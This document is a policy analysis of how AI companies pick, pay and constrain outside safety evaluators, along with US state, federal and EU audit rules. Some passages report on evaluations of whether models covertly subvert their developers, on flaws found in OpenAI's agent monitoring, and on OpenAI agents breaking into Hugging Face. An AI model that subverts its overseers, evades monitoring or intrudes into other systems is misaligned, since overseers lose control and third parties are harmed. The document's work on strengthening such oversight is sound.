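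Even a fair test would need far more data than nine developers can provide. Suppose badly graded developers have a 20% chance of a serious incident each year and well-graded ones 10%, which would make the grades very useful predictors. To have a good chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 200 developer-years of data from each group, which would take nine developers more than 40 years to produce. Researchers would learn more quickly from smaller, more frequent failures, such as missed safety approvals or test results that a company promised to publish and didn't. Outsiders can already count the unpublished results, but counting missed approvals requires an auditor with access to internal records.

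## How AI companies' outside evaluators are chosen, paid and published

In 2025 and 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began showing internal material to a few outside organisations. The companies chose nearly all of these evaluators themselves, but payment, access and publication rights varied widely, even between two agreements with the same evaluator. The cases are too few, and differ in too many ways, to measure the effect of any single term, but they show which terms developers have accepted and how much the public got to read.

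### Anthropic's evaluators

METR first reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in October 2025. METR (2025) lists three kinds of non-public evidence it received: existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. In early 2026 Anthropic also gave METR the full text of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, including passages cut from the public version. METR (2026) discusses both the cuts and Anthropic's argument. This is useful to readers, who otherwise have only the company's word that the missing passages don't matter.

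In September 2026 Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, whose role goes beyond reviewing finished documents. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Accenture will attack the newest models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will fund the work directly, but it said in the announcement that the money should come from a shared pool or from governments, and that neither source exists yet.

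A month later Anthropic described three tiers of access, which NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* sets out:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can dispute in public.
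- Those in the third have access much like an employee's, with publication rights similar to the second tier's.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after this review. For now, readers of a favourable SecureBio review can't tell whether Anthropic would have approved an unfavourable one.

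METR is in the third tier. Six of its employees have desks at Anthropic, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Clubic reports that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though the company generally tries to share such details when the stakes justify it. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks. The rest of METR, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects, can't see what the team is doing. This protects Anthropic's secrets but prevents the team's colleagues from checking its judgement.

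These terms followed a dispute in which, Reuters had reported, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The day before Anthropic announced the tiers, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. Credible evaluators are scarce, which gives them some bargaining power with a company that has publicly promised them access.

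### What Anthropic cut from METR's report

METR's report of 5 November 2026 on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research is the clearest example of how redaction affects a published result. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times.

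Access to unreleased models and a private report changed what METR could find. Anthropic's published report on the model Haiku 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.7 times, while METR got 1.9 on the company's own index because it could include models that Anthropic had not yet released. METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." Graders who work only from public documents could not have made that comparison.

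Anthropic had the right to cut any non-public information from METR's report. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report, METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, reveal whether Anthropic had made cuts, and say whether its findings depended on the cut material. Anthropic cut much of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal.

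Relying on METR's judgement matters more because the evidence didn't point clearly one way. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible readings and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Other experts might have reached a different estimate from the same data, but they can't use it to make their own.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worried about. This is a serious argument, although Anthropic had a commercial interest in secrecy and was also deciding how much secrecy safety required. A second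 outside body could read the uncut report and say whether it agreed with METR, which would give readers a check without publishing the sensitive details.

METR's report is also a weak test of whether an evaluator can publish something that hurts the company. Faster progress is alarming for safety, but investors may welcome it, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. McCandlish also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. A finding that managers had ignored a safety rule would be a harder test. The report also doesn't show how the narrower redaction rights in the October agreement will work, because McCandlish described METR's work on the report as separate from the embedded evaluations.

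### OpenAI's evaluators

OpenAI's earlier outside evaluations were mostly tests of its models. In survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and government institutes in the US and UK as testers. It had given outside testers early versions of its o3 model, and it reported on their findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant". METR also published its own report on o3, so readers did not have to rely entirely on the findings OpenAI chose to report.

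In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR investigated without charging a fee. Mother Jones reports that two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit at first had two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. The investigators had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. METR published the findings on 26 August.

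During the same summer, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research each sent one researcher to spend three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its own agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI had them accompanied on site and its devices never left the building. They found several weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected its live safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it had cut.

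A report that doesn't mention redactions deserves very different levels of trust under the two companies' terms. Suppose that companies cut important evidence from 40% of such reports. A report without a warning still has a 40% chance of missing something important if evaluators can't disclose the cuts, but almost no chance if they can and always do.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows that a company's right to withhold evidence doesn't always keep much from readers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company could then approve which non-public evidence METR released, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. The public report begins with METR's statement that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had withheld nothing important to the report's conclusions.

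### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators. It linked them to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies had signed in September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each evaluator will do:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
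- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. A second assessment will cover monitoring.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its models after their main training.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, to help find faults.

Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are the most detailed. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports on four claims that Apollo will test. One claim is that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, and another is that models have not tried to subvert them during internal use.

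OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. These terms protect unfavourable conclusions better than the evidence for them, so Apollo's readers could end up in the same position as METR's readers in November.

Under a separate rule, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it (the agreement calls this an "attestation") or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that managers had skipped a safety test to meet a deadline, Apollo could look for records that prove it or ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refused and Apollo found no records, Apollo could say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it couldn't tell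 readers about the skipped test.

This rule keeps rumours and honest mistakes out of a public report. But it gives the company a say over evidence that employees give against it. If only a few employees have permission to talk to Apollo, a request for an attestation could also reveal to managers which of them had talked.

Apollo had not announced a start date, according to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, so its four months can't end before mid-March 2027. The most recent work on METR's list of updates is its reviews of two chapters of Anthropic's August risk report. METR published the review of the misalignment chapter on 20 October and the review of the automated research chapter on 5 November.

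### The terms compared

In the table, "unclear" marks terms that press reports do not specify. "No fee" means METR takes no payment for the work and relies on donations.

| Evaluator and task | Who chose it | Who pays | Access | What the company can withhold | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR: Anthropic's risk reports, from 2025 | Anthropic | No fee | Cut passages, internal documents, answers to questions | Parts of its own report; METR comments on the cuts | Opinion on Anthropic's argument |
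| METR: pilot at four companies, early 2026 | METR ran it; each company agreed | No fee | Internal models and non-public evidence | Its own non-public evidence | Public report, plus a private one for each company |
| METR and others: Hugging Face incident | OpenAI admitted them | No fee | Six days on site | Unclear | Public report |
| METR and Redwood: monitoring at OpenAI, summer 2026 | OpenAI | No fee for METR | Code, documents, some staff | Sensitive details, without the evaluators disclosing the cuts | Full report for OpenAI, public summary |
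| METR: speed of Anthropic's research, autumn 2026 | Anthropic | No fee | Internal data, staff interviews | Any non-public information, but METR can say that cuts mattered | Estimates with ranges |
| METR: embedded at Anthropic | Anthropic | No fee | Close to an employee's | Narrow categories, open to public dispute | Public assessments |
| SecureBio: Anthropic's weapons chapter | Anthropic | Unclear | Narrow | The whole review | Review of one chapter |
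| Accenture: Anthropic's models | Anthropic | Anthropic | Less than METR's | More than with METR | Unclear |
| Apollo: subversion by OpenAI's models | OpenAI | Unclear | Selected models and data, approved staff | Confidential details; unconfirmed staff accounts | Two reports on four claims |
| METR: OpenAI's largest training run | OpenAI | No fee | Records and versions from that run | Unclear | Unclear |
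| Transluce: OpenAI's alignment tests | OpenAI | Unclear | Approved models, documents and researchers | Unclear | Unclear |
| Goodfire: OpenAI's training runs | OpenAI | Unclear | Models' internal workings | Unclear | Findings for OpenAI's staff, some of them published |

None of these evaluators has said it will give a company an overall grade or a pass. Apollo's test of four claims comes closest to pass/fail, and each claim could be true, false or unresolved. METR gave a number with a wide range, which is more informative than a verdict but leaves readers to decide how to act on it.

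Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of its research. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, who read her colleagues' report and thought that Anthropic had already crossed it. But if an estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3, it is unclear whether a threshold within that range has been crossed. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own account of where it stands. Anthropic will then be interpreting its own threshold, using evidence it has shared only with METR.

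### Who picks the evaluators

Experts told Reuters that they were concerned about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluator's team and can choose which OpenAI employees the team talks to. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts the evaluator Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

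Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to talk to people who aren't on the list, that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. AEF-1, which METR (2025) mentions, is at least a starting point for standards, since it covers the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations in general.

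There is little sign that either company looked for a lenient evaluator, as firms did in Pensamiento and Valdés's experiment. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI broke Altman's promise but still calls the four evaluators credible partners. Anthropic gave its widest access to an evaluator that had been commenting on its redactions for months. It says evaluators must not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

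A company that picks a strict evaluator can still give it a narrow task. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's alignment assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. Someone other than management could ask for a broader assessment. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust should at least request an outside review of the next risk report.

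### Fees and other ties

Anthropic funds Accenture's evaluation work, and Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture in fees over five years, Accenture would receive $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of its roughly $70 billion in annual revenue. Even a share this small could matter, since Enron's share of Arthur Andersen's revenue also seemed too small to matter.

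As a large customer, Accenture has its own reason to want Claude to be safe, but it also has reasons to avoid quarrelling publicly with an important supplier or finding fault with a product it has adopted so widely. Anthropic has replied frankly that it would prefer someone else to pay, but that preference doesn't change Accenture's incentives in the meantime. Accenture also hardly meets Anthropic's own requirement of no financial dependence.

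Goodfire's position at OpenAI is similar. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable if it did not sell. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but the possibility of another offer could matter far more to its owners than any fee. OpenAI says the main audience for Goodfire's findings is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement closely resembles contract work. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but readers should treat its publications as accounts from a company helping OpenAI, not as independent audits.

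Critics have also pointed to personal ties. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, which received grants of about $1.5 million in 2022 on the recommendation of the funder Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive at the time, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. This connection is old and indirect, and METR has since raised about $71 million in commitments over six months.

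Everyday familiarity may matter more to evaluators' independence. Six METR employees now work among Anthropic's staff, who are supposed to treat them as colleagues. Much slighter contact with one side biased the forensic experts in Murrie's experiment. Anthropic compares its scheme to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that bank examiners report to a regulator. METR can limit the effect of familiarity by having people outside the embedded team repeat some of its judgements, but the confidentiality wall makes that difficult.

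### Small teams in large companies

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and to leave much unreviewed. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the same arrangement the best news he had seen all week. Both can be right, because six people inside can find problems that outsiders would not see and still miss most of what goes on.

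METR replies that its reports will openly describe their scope, access and other limits. That should stop readers from assuming that METR checked everything, but it doesn't widen the checks. The November report somewhat supports Krell's worry. METR found no major obstacle to further rapid progress over the next 12 months, but its understanding of possible obstacles changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident of its final view. If the review had lasted five weeks instead of 11, METR might have published a different view.

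The Hugging Face investigation was much smaller. Three people spent six days on site, at most 18 working days in total, compared with about 24 working months for Apollo's team. METR's access at Anthropic looks strong enough for AAL-2 on Brundage and colleagues' scale, but METR has so far published only on selected questions, far short of the company-wide coverage that AAL-3 requires. Readers who hear that METR has "employee-level access" could easily overestimate how much of Anthropic it has checked.

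### Unpaid but still dependent

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, so it can't lose a fee by displeasing a developer. But according to METR's *Featured Research*, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units in which they measure use of their models. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A developer that disliked a report could give METR less access or fewer tokens in the future.

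METR depends heavily on this cooperation. Its list of assessments marks only a few as having had "no company involvement", and all of these concern models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba that anyone could download. An outside evaluator can't assess an unreleased model or a company's internal records without the developer's cooperation, so the developer decides whether such an assessment takes place and how thorough it can be. OpenAI, for example, initially limited the Hugging Face investigation to two days.

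DeAngelo's argument about future fees therefore also applies to unpaid auditors, who stand to lose access instead of income. Losing access could even cost METR money indirectly, since donors support it partly because it can see what others can't. But those donors presumably also want candid reports, and would value METR much less if it seemed to be protecting a developer. METR's statement that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration suggests that the pressure to be candid has some force. No evidence yet shows which pressure would be stronger if METR found something that could seriously damage a company.

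The companies' replies deal mostly with the current round of work. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, told critics that evaluators were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use. Neither statement guarantees that an evaluator will be invited back after a harsh report.

Developers have good reasons to keep some control. Evaluators who work with several companies could pass secrets between them, and outsiders could steal secrets from the evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had taken one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But a developer can protect its secrets without keeping the right to end an evaluation at will. It could promise access for several years and reserve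 the right to withdraw it only for a breach of confidentiality or security. An evaluator with such a contract would have much less to fear from publishing unfavorable findings, even if the developer had chosen that evaluator.

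## What laws and reform proposals say about results and auditors

A law requiring annual audits would stop a developer from ending them after a harsh report, although the developer could still replace the auditor. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to impose this requirement on frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California then passed two laws on who may audit AI systems, and a bill in Congress would go further than either state. None of these measures requires a banded rating, and all let the developer choose its auditor.

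| Text | Status in November 2026 | Form of result | How the auditor is chosen and paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits start in 2028 | Whether the developer "substantially complied", plus any material deviations | Developer chooses and pays |
| California SB 813 | Law; developers can ignore it | Not prescribed | Developer chooses and may pay market rates |
| California AB 1405 | Law; auditors must register from 2029 | Findings and remedies, no scale | Developer chooses, subject to rules on conflicts of interest |
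| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House of Representatives | Compliance for large developers, adequacy for the largest | Developer chooses and pays; the largest must use a licensed auditor |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary; published in July 2025 | Results of model evaluations | Developer appoints the evaluator |
| White House Accord | Voluntary; signed in September 2026 | Not prescribed | Left to the company |

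### Compliance audits in Illinois

Illinois SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. From January 2028 they must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance. The developer can pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the findings, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other.

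These rules don't address the auditor's hope of being rehired the next year. A developer can change auditors every year without explaining why. The Act also doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large commercial relationship, such as Accenture's with Anthropic, would disqualify an auditor.

The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. This comes close to a pass/fail result with an explanation. But the Act defines neither "substantially" nor "material", so an auditor could turn a fail into a pass by treating a skipped safety approval as immaterial. Los Angeles restaurant inspectors did something similar when they chose the smaller of two deductions. Readers can judge only the deviations that the auditor lists.

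The Act requires a framework to cover ten subjects, including the security of model weights and the risks of internal use. It sets few standards for how good the measures must be, so a framework may comply fully even if its measures are weak.

The developer must publish the report with a short summary within 30 days of receiving it. It can cut trade secrets and security details if it describes the cuts and the reasons for them. State officials can ask for the report, but the developer may redact their copy too. The auditor does not have to confirm that the summary is fair, although Brundage and colleagues recommend this.

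Critics in Illinois asked who would be qualified to conduct the audits. The Republican leader in the state senate complained that an early version of the bill would have let his next-door neighbour be an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Legislators then tightened the definition of an auditor, but TechNet, a technology industry group, still objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argue that the law describes a profession that doesn't exist yet. Both criticisms are fair, but the second should weaken as the 2028 deadline gives firms a reason to train auditors.

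### California's rules for auditors

California regulates auditors but doesn't require developers to hire them. Under SB 813 (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), a state agency will designate auditors with proven expertise as independent verification organisations (IVOs). It can suspend an IVO for conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor security. An IVO may charge the company it assesses, but only at market rates and on terms that don't depend on the result. The market-rate limit should make it harder for a company to reward a favourable result with a high fee.

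A developer's main incentive to use an IVO is legal. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court can consider that an audit took place, though this doesn't settle the case. The law doesn't require the audit to have been favourable, but a court would presumably want to know whether it was.

AB 1405 restricts auditors' other ties. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, anyone who audits compliance with the state's AI laws must register from 2029. Auditors can't review their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the developer within the previous 12 months. They must keep their reports and supporting evidence for at least ten years, which would let someone check an audit years later.

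Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, thinks a conflict of interest remains. She said evaluators had told her they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing about "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers. METR takes no fees for its risk assessments, so the pressure presumably comes from its need for access.

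In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up implementation of both laws. The new deadlines are May 2027 for the IVO criteria and December 2027 for the main work on the registry (Asianet Newsable, *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, 2026). Newsom also asked a group of experts whether the state should require frontier developers to host an IVO on site (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"*, 2026).

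The group has now reported, and it wants the state to set baseline safety standards and require independent verification from training through to deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the group would license auditors, revoke the licences of those that lose their independence, and have the state consider assigning auditors itself. Neither list of recommendations includes embedded evaluators, though it would be hard to verify a model during training without regular access to the developer. These are still only recommendations, but legislators can propose bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign them.

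### The federal bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two kinds of audit. Large developers, with at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, would need an annual compliance audit on nearly the same terms as in Illinois. Very large ones, with at least $10 billion of spending and more than $5 billion of revenue, would also have to hire an IVO licensed by the Department of Commerce to assess whether their risk management is adequate. The second kind of audit would work as follows:

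1. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the department and the developer at the same time. It lists any failure, deficiency or material weakness and recommends corrections.
2. Within 14 days the developer tells the IVO what it has done or intends to do.
3. Within another seven days the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
4. The developer sends the opinion to the department, no later than 30 days after receiving the original report.

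The final opinion is a pass or fail, but it can be based on what the developer promises to do. A developer whose model weights are unprotected could pass because it has a good plan to protect them. The developer would have to publish the IVO's report, with redactions, but not the IVO's opinion on the developer's response. The public could therefore read about a weakness without learning whether the IVO accepted the proposed remedy.

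The bill's definition of "adequate" is also odd. Safeguards are adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected cost is $10 billion, so on a simple reading the model would pass if its expected benefits were worth $11 billion. A more profitable or useful model could pass with weaker safeguards. An auditor hired for its knowledge of AI safety would also have to forecast economic benefits.

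Other parts of the bill are better designed. To keep results current, an IVO would have to report within seven days if it learned that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. The department could read the uncut report, overrule excessive redactions, and order another assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, which would amount to a back-check. Congress's auditors would also report every year on how independent the IVOs are from the industry.

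But the bill would protect IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where a victim could prove wilful misconduct. Without some protection, a small IVO might refuse to risk damages far larger than it could pay. However, DeFond and colleagues gave fear of lawsuits as one reason for American auditors' willingness to warn about failing clients, and the bill would give IVOs much less reason to fear lawsuits.

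Accounting Today published a call for much stronger independence than the bill provides, arguing that an examiner's funding shapes what it is willing to find. OpenAI supports the independent audits but hasn't endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill was still in committee in mid-September and that its sponsor hoped for a hearing in November. If it passed, the bill would override state audit rules on catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 315 as one of them.

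### Two voluntary texts

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a recognised way to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. It sets out when signatories need an independent assessment (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). The developer appoints the evaluators, and can proceed without them if a proper search finds nobody qualified. These evaluations cover models, so they provide evidence about safety management but not a verdict on it.

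The White House Accord is a one-page agreement between President Trump and six technology companies. National Law Review describes its four layers of control: internal safeguards, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives both sets of findings. The Accord has no penalties, sets no qualifications for auditors, and doesn't require anyone to publish results. A company could therefore comply while hiring a lenient auditor and keeping the report secret. The board committee may be the Accord's most useful feature, because management can more easily suppress a report that nobody else receives.

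Supporters of voluntary audits can point to drawbacks of making them mandatory. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when the law requires an assessment, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan replied, in effect, that companies may use voluntary tests to reassure the public without seriously looking for problems. Frontier developers have given some evaluators more access than any law yet requires, which supports O'Shaughnessy's view, but a developer with something serious to hide is the least likely to volunteer for an audit.

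More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have asked developers to admit several evaluation groups and give each one the same access as the developer's own safety staff and full control over what it publishes. Because each group would decide what to publish, a developer couldn't admit three groups and release only the most favourable report.

### Alternatives to letting the developer choose and pay

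The main proposals change different parts of the relationship between developer and auditor.

| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Main new bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund or levy | The fund | Developers, through contributions | Sparing the industry as a whole |
| Public assignment | A public body | The developer, at a fixed fee, or a pool | Officials' political interests |
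| Government auditors | Officials do the audit | Taxpayers or a levy | Political pressure, dependence on industry expertise |
| Licensed verifiers | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | Competing to be quick, cheap and lenient |
| Liability insurance | The insurer | The insurer, out of premiums | Ignoring harm that the policy doesn't cover |
| An overseer of auditors | The developer | The developer pays the auditor; a levy pays the overseer | Close ties between overseer and auditors |

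### Pooled funds and levies

Koivula and Tlaie want each leading developer to pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They estimate that each company would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would decide who qualifies as an assessor, select one for each developer, pay it, and replace it after a set period. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

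The amounts look sufficient, since even the smallest contribution should pay for several AAL-2 audits at the cost Brundage and colleagues estimated. Setting contributions as a share of spending also raises the budget automatically as developers grow, but it would give them an incentive to classify less of their spending as general-purpose AI.

The fund would replace the developer as the auditors' client, so auditors would want to please its managers instead. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, should provide the initial money and that industry should advise the fund. If the fund's managers seemed keen to avoid bad publicity for the industry, every auditor would have the same reason to be lenient, and readers couldn't detect this by comparing developers' reports. Koivula and Tlaie would balance industry's input with civil society's, but this helps only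 if developers can't dismiss the managers.

Voluntary contributions would give developers another way to apply pressure. If six developers contributed equally, any one of them could cut the budget by a sixth by leaving. A compulsory levy would prevent this, as levies on listed companies do for the PCAOB, which oversees company auditors in the United States. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to share the cost, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Whoever contributes, the fund would need a law or binding contracts to make developers open their records.

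### Assignment by a public body

If California followed its experts' suggestion, officials would keep a list of licensed auditors, exclude those with ties to the developer, and assign one of the rest. The developer could still pay the auditor, but the state would set the price in advance. This would remove the main source of leniency found in the experiments.

The policy researcher Keller Scholl objects in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that random assignment destroys the competition that is supposed to push auditors to develop better tests. A firm that gets a third of the work however well it performs has little to gain by improving.

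Instead of using an equal lottery, officials could give auditors more work when back-checks confirm their findings, much as the Gujarat scheme paid more for accuracy. Auditors would then compete on accuracy rather than for the developer's approval. This would work better for factual checks than for judgements about adequacy, which are harder to back-check.

Assigning auditors by lottery is less useful when there are few audit firms, because the firm drawn may lack specialists in biological weapons. The lead auditor could subcontract that part of the audit, as the FRONTIER Act would allow. Officials who assign auditors might also want to protect a local employer or look tough on an unpopular company. Publishing the assignment rules and the reason for any exception would make such bias easier to spot.

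### Government auditors

A public agency could also do the audits itself. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk fields, including aircraft certification, medical software and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Governments tended to be more involved where risks to outsiders were severe or uncertain, where a company's claims were hard to check, and where the information was sensitive, conditions that all apply to frontier AI.

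Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical model evaluations, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Under public oversight, private firms could handle governance and security audits, and tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs. Private firms would therefore still do much of an audit of safety management. Stein and colleagues reason that other industries have long experience with such audits, but auditors in those industries have often been lenient toward paying clients.

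A government auditor has no contract to lose and can have a legal right of access. But it may hire slowly, pay too little to attract specialists, and depend on developers to explain their technology. Stein and colleagues estimate, roughly by their own account, that large jurisdictions might need hundreds of staff. Their study describes how governments divide the work but doesn't measure which division produces better audits, so it is weak evidence that public auditors would do better in AI.

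Political pressure is the main new danger. A government that buys AI for its armed forces may not welcome a bad result for its supplier. Scholl uses the example of vaccines to make a related point about private verifiers, that sound facts about safety don't keep a subject out of politics. A fixed term for the agency's head and a duty to publish would reduce the risk, but a future government could repeal both.

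### Competing licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act's IVOs come from an idea that Gillian Hadfield, a member of California's expert group, developed with Jack Clark of Anthropic. The government sets the outcome it wants and licenses private organisations to check whether developers achieve it. Developers choose among these organisations, which compete for their business. An organisation can lose its licence if it approves developers that don't achieve the outcome.

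Some versions also protect developers from lawsuits. *Liability for Misuse of Models* describes a proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball in which a certified developer would not be liable for harm that its customers cause by misusing its models. Connecticut's pilot scheme allows up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Legal protection makes a certificate valuable even if nobody believes it, which increases the temptation to find a lenient verifier.

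Andrew Freedman, who leads Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes this model, argues that the technology changes too fast for fixed rules. He favours "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes" (Fathom, 2026). Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation similarly defends the federal bill because it licenses verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law.

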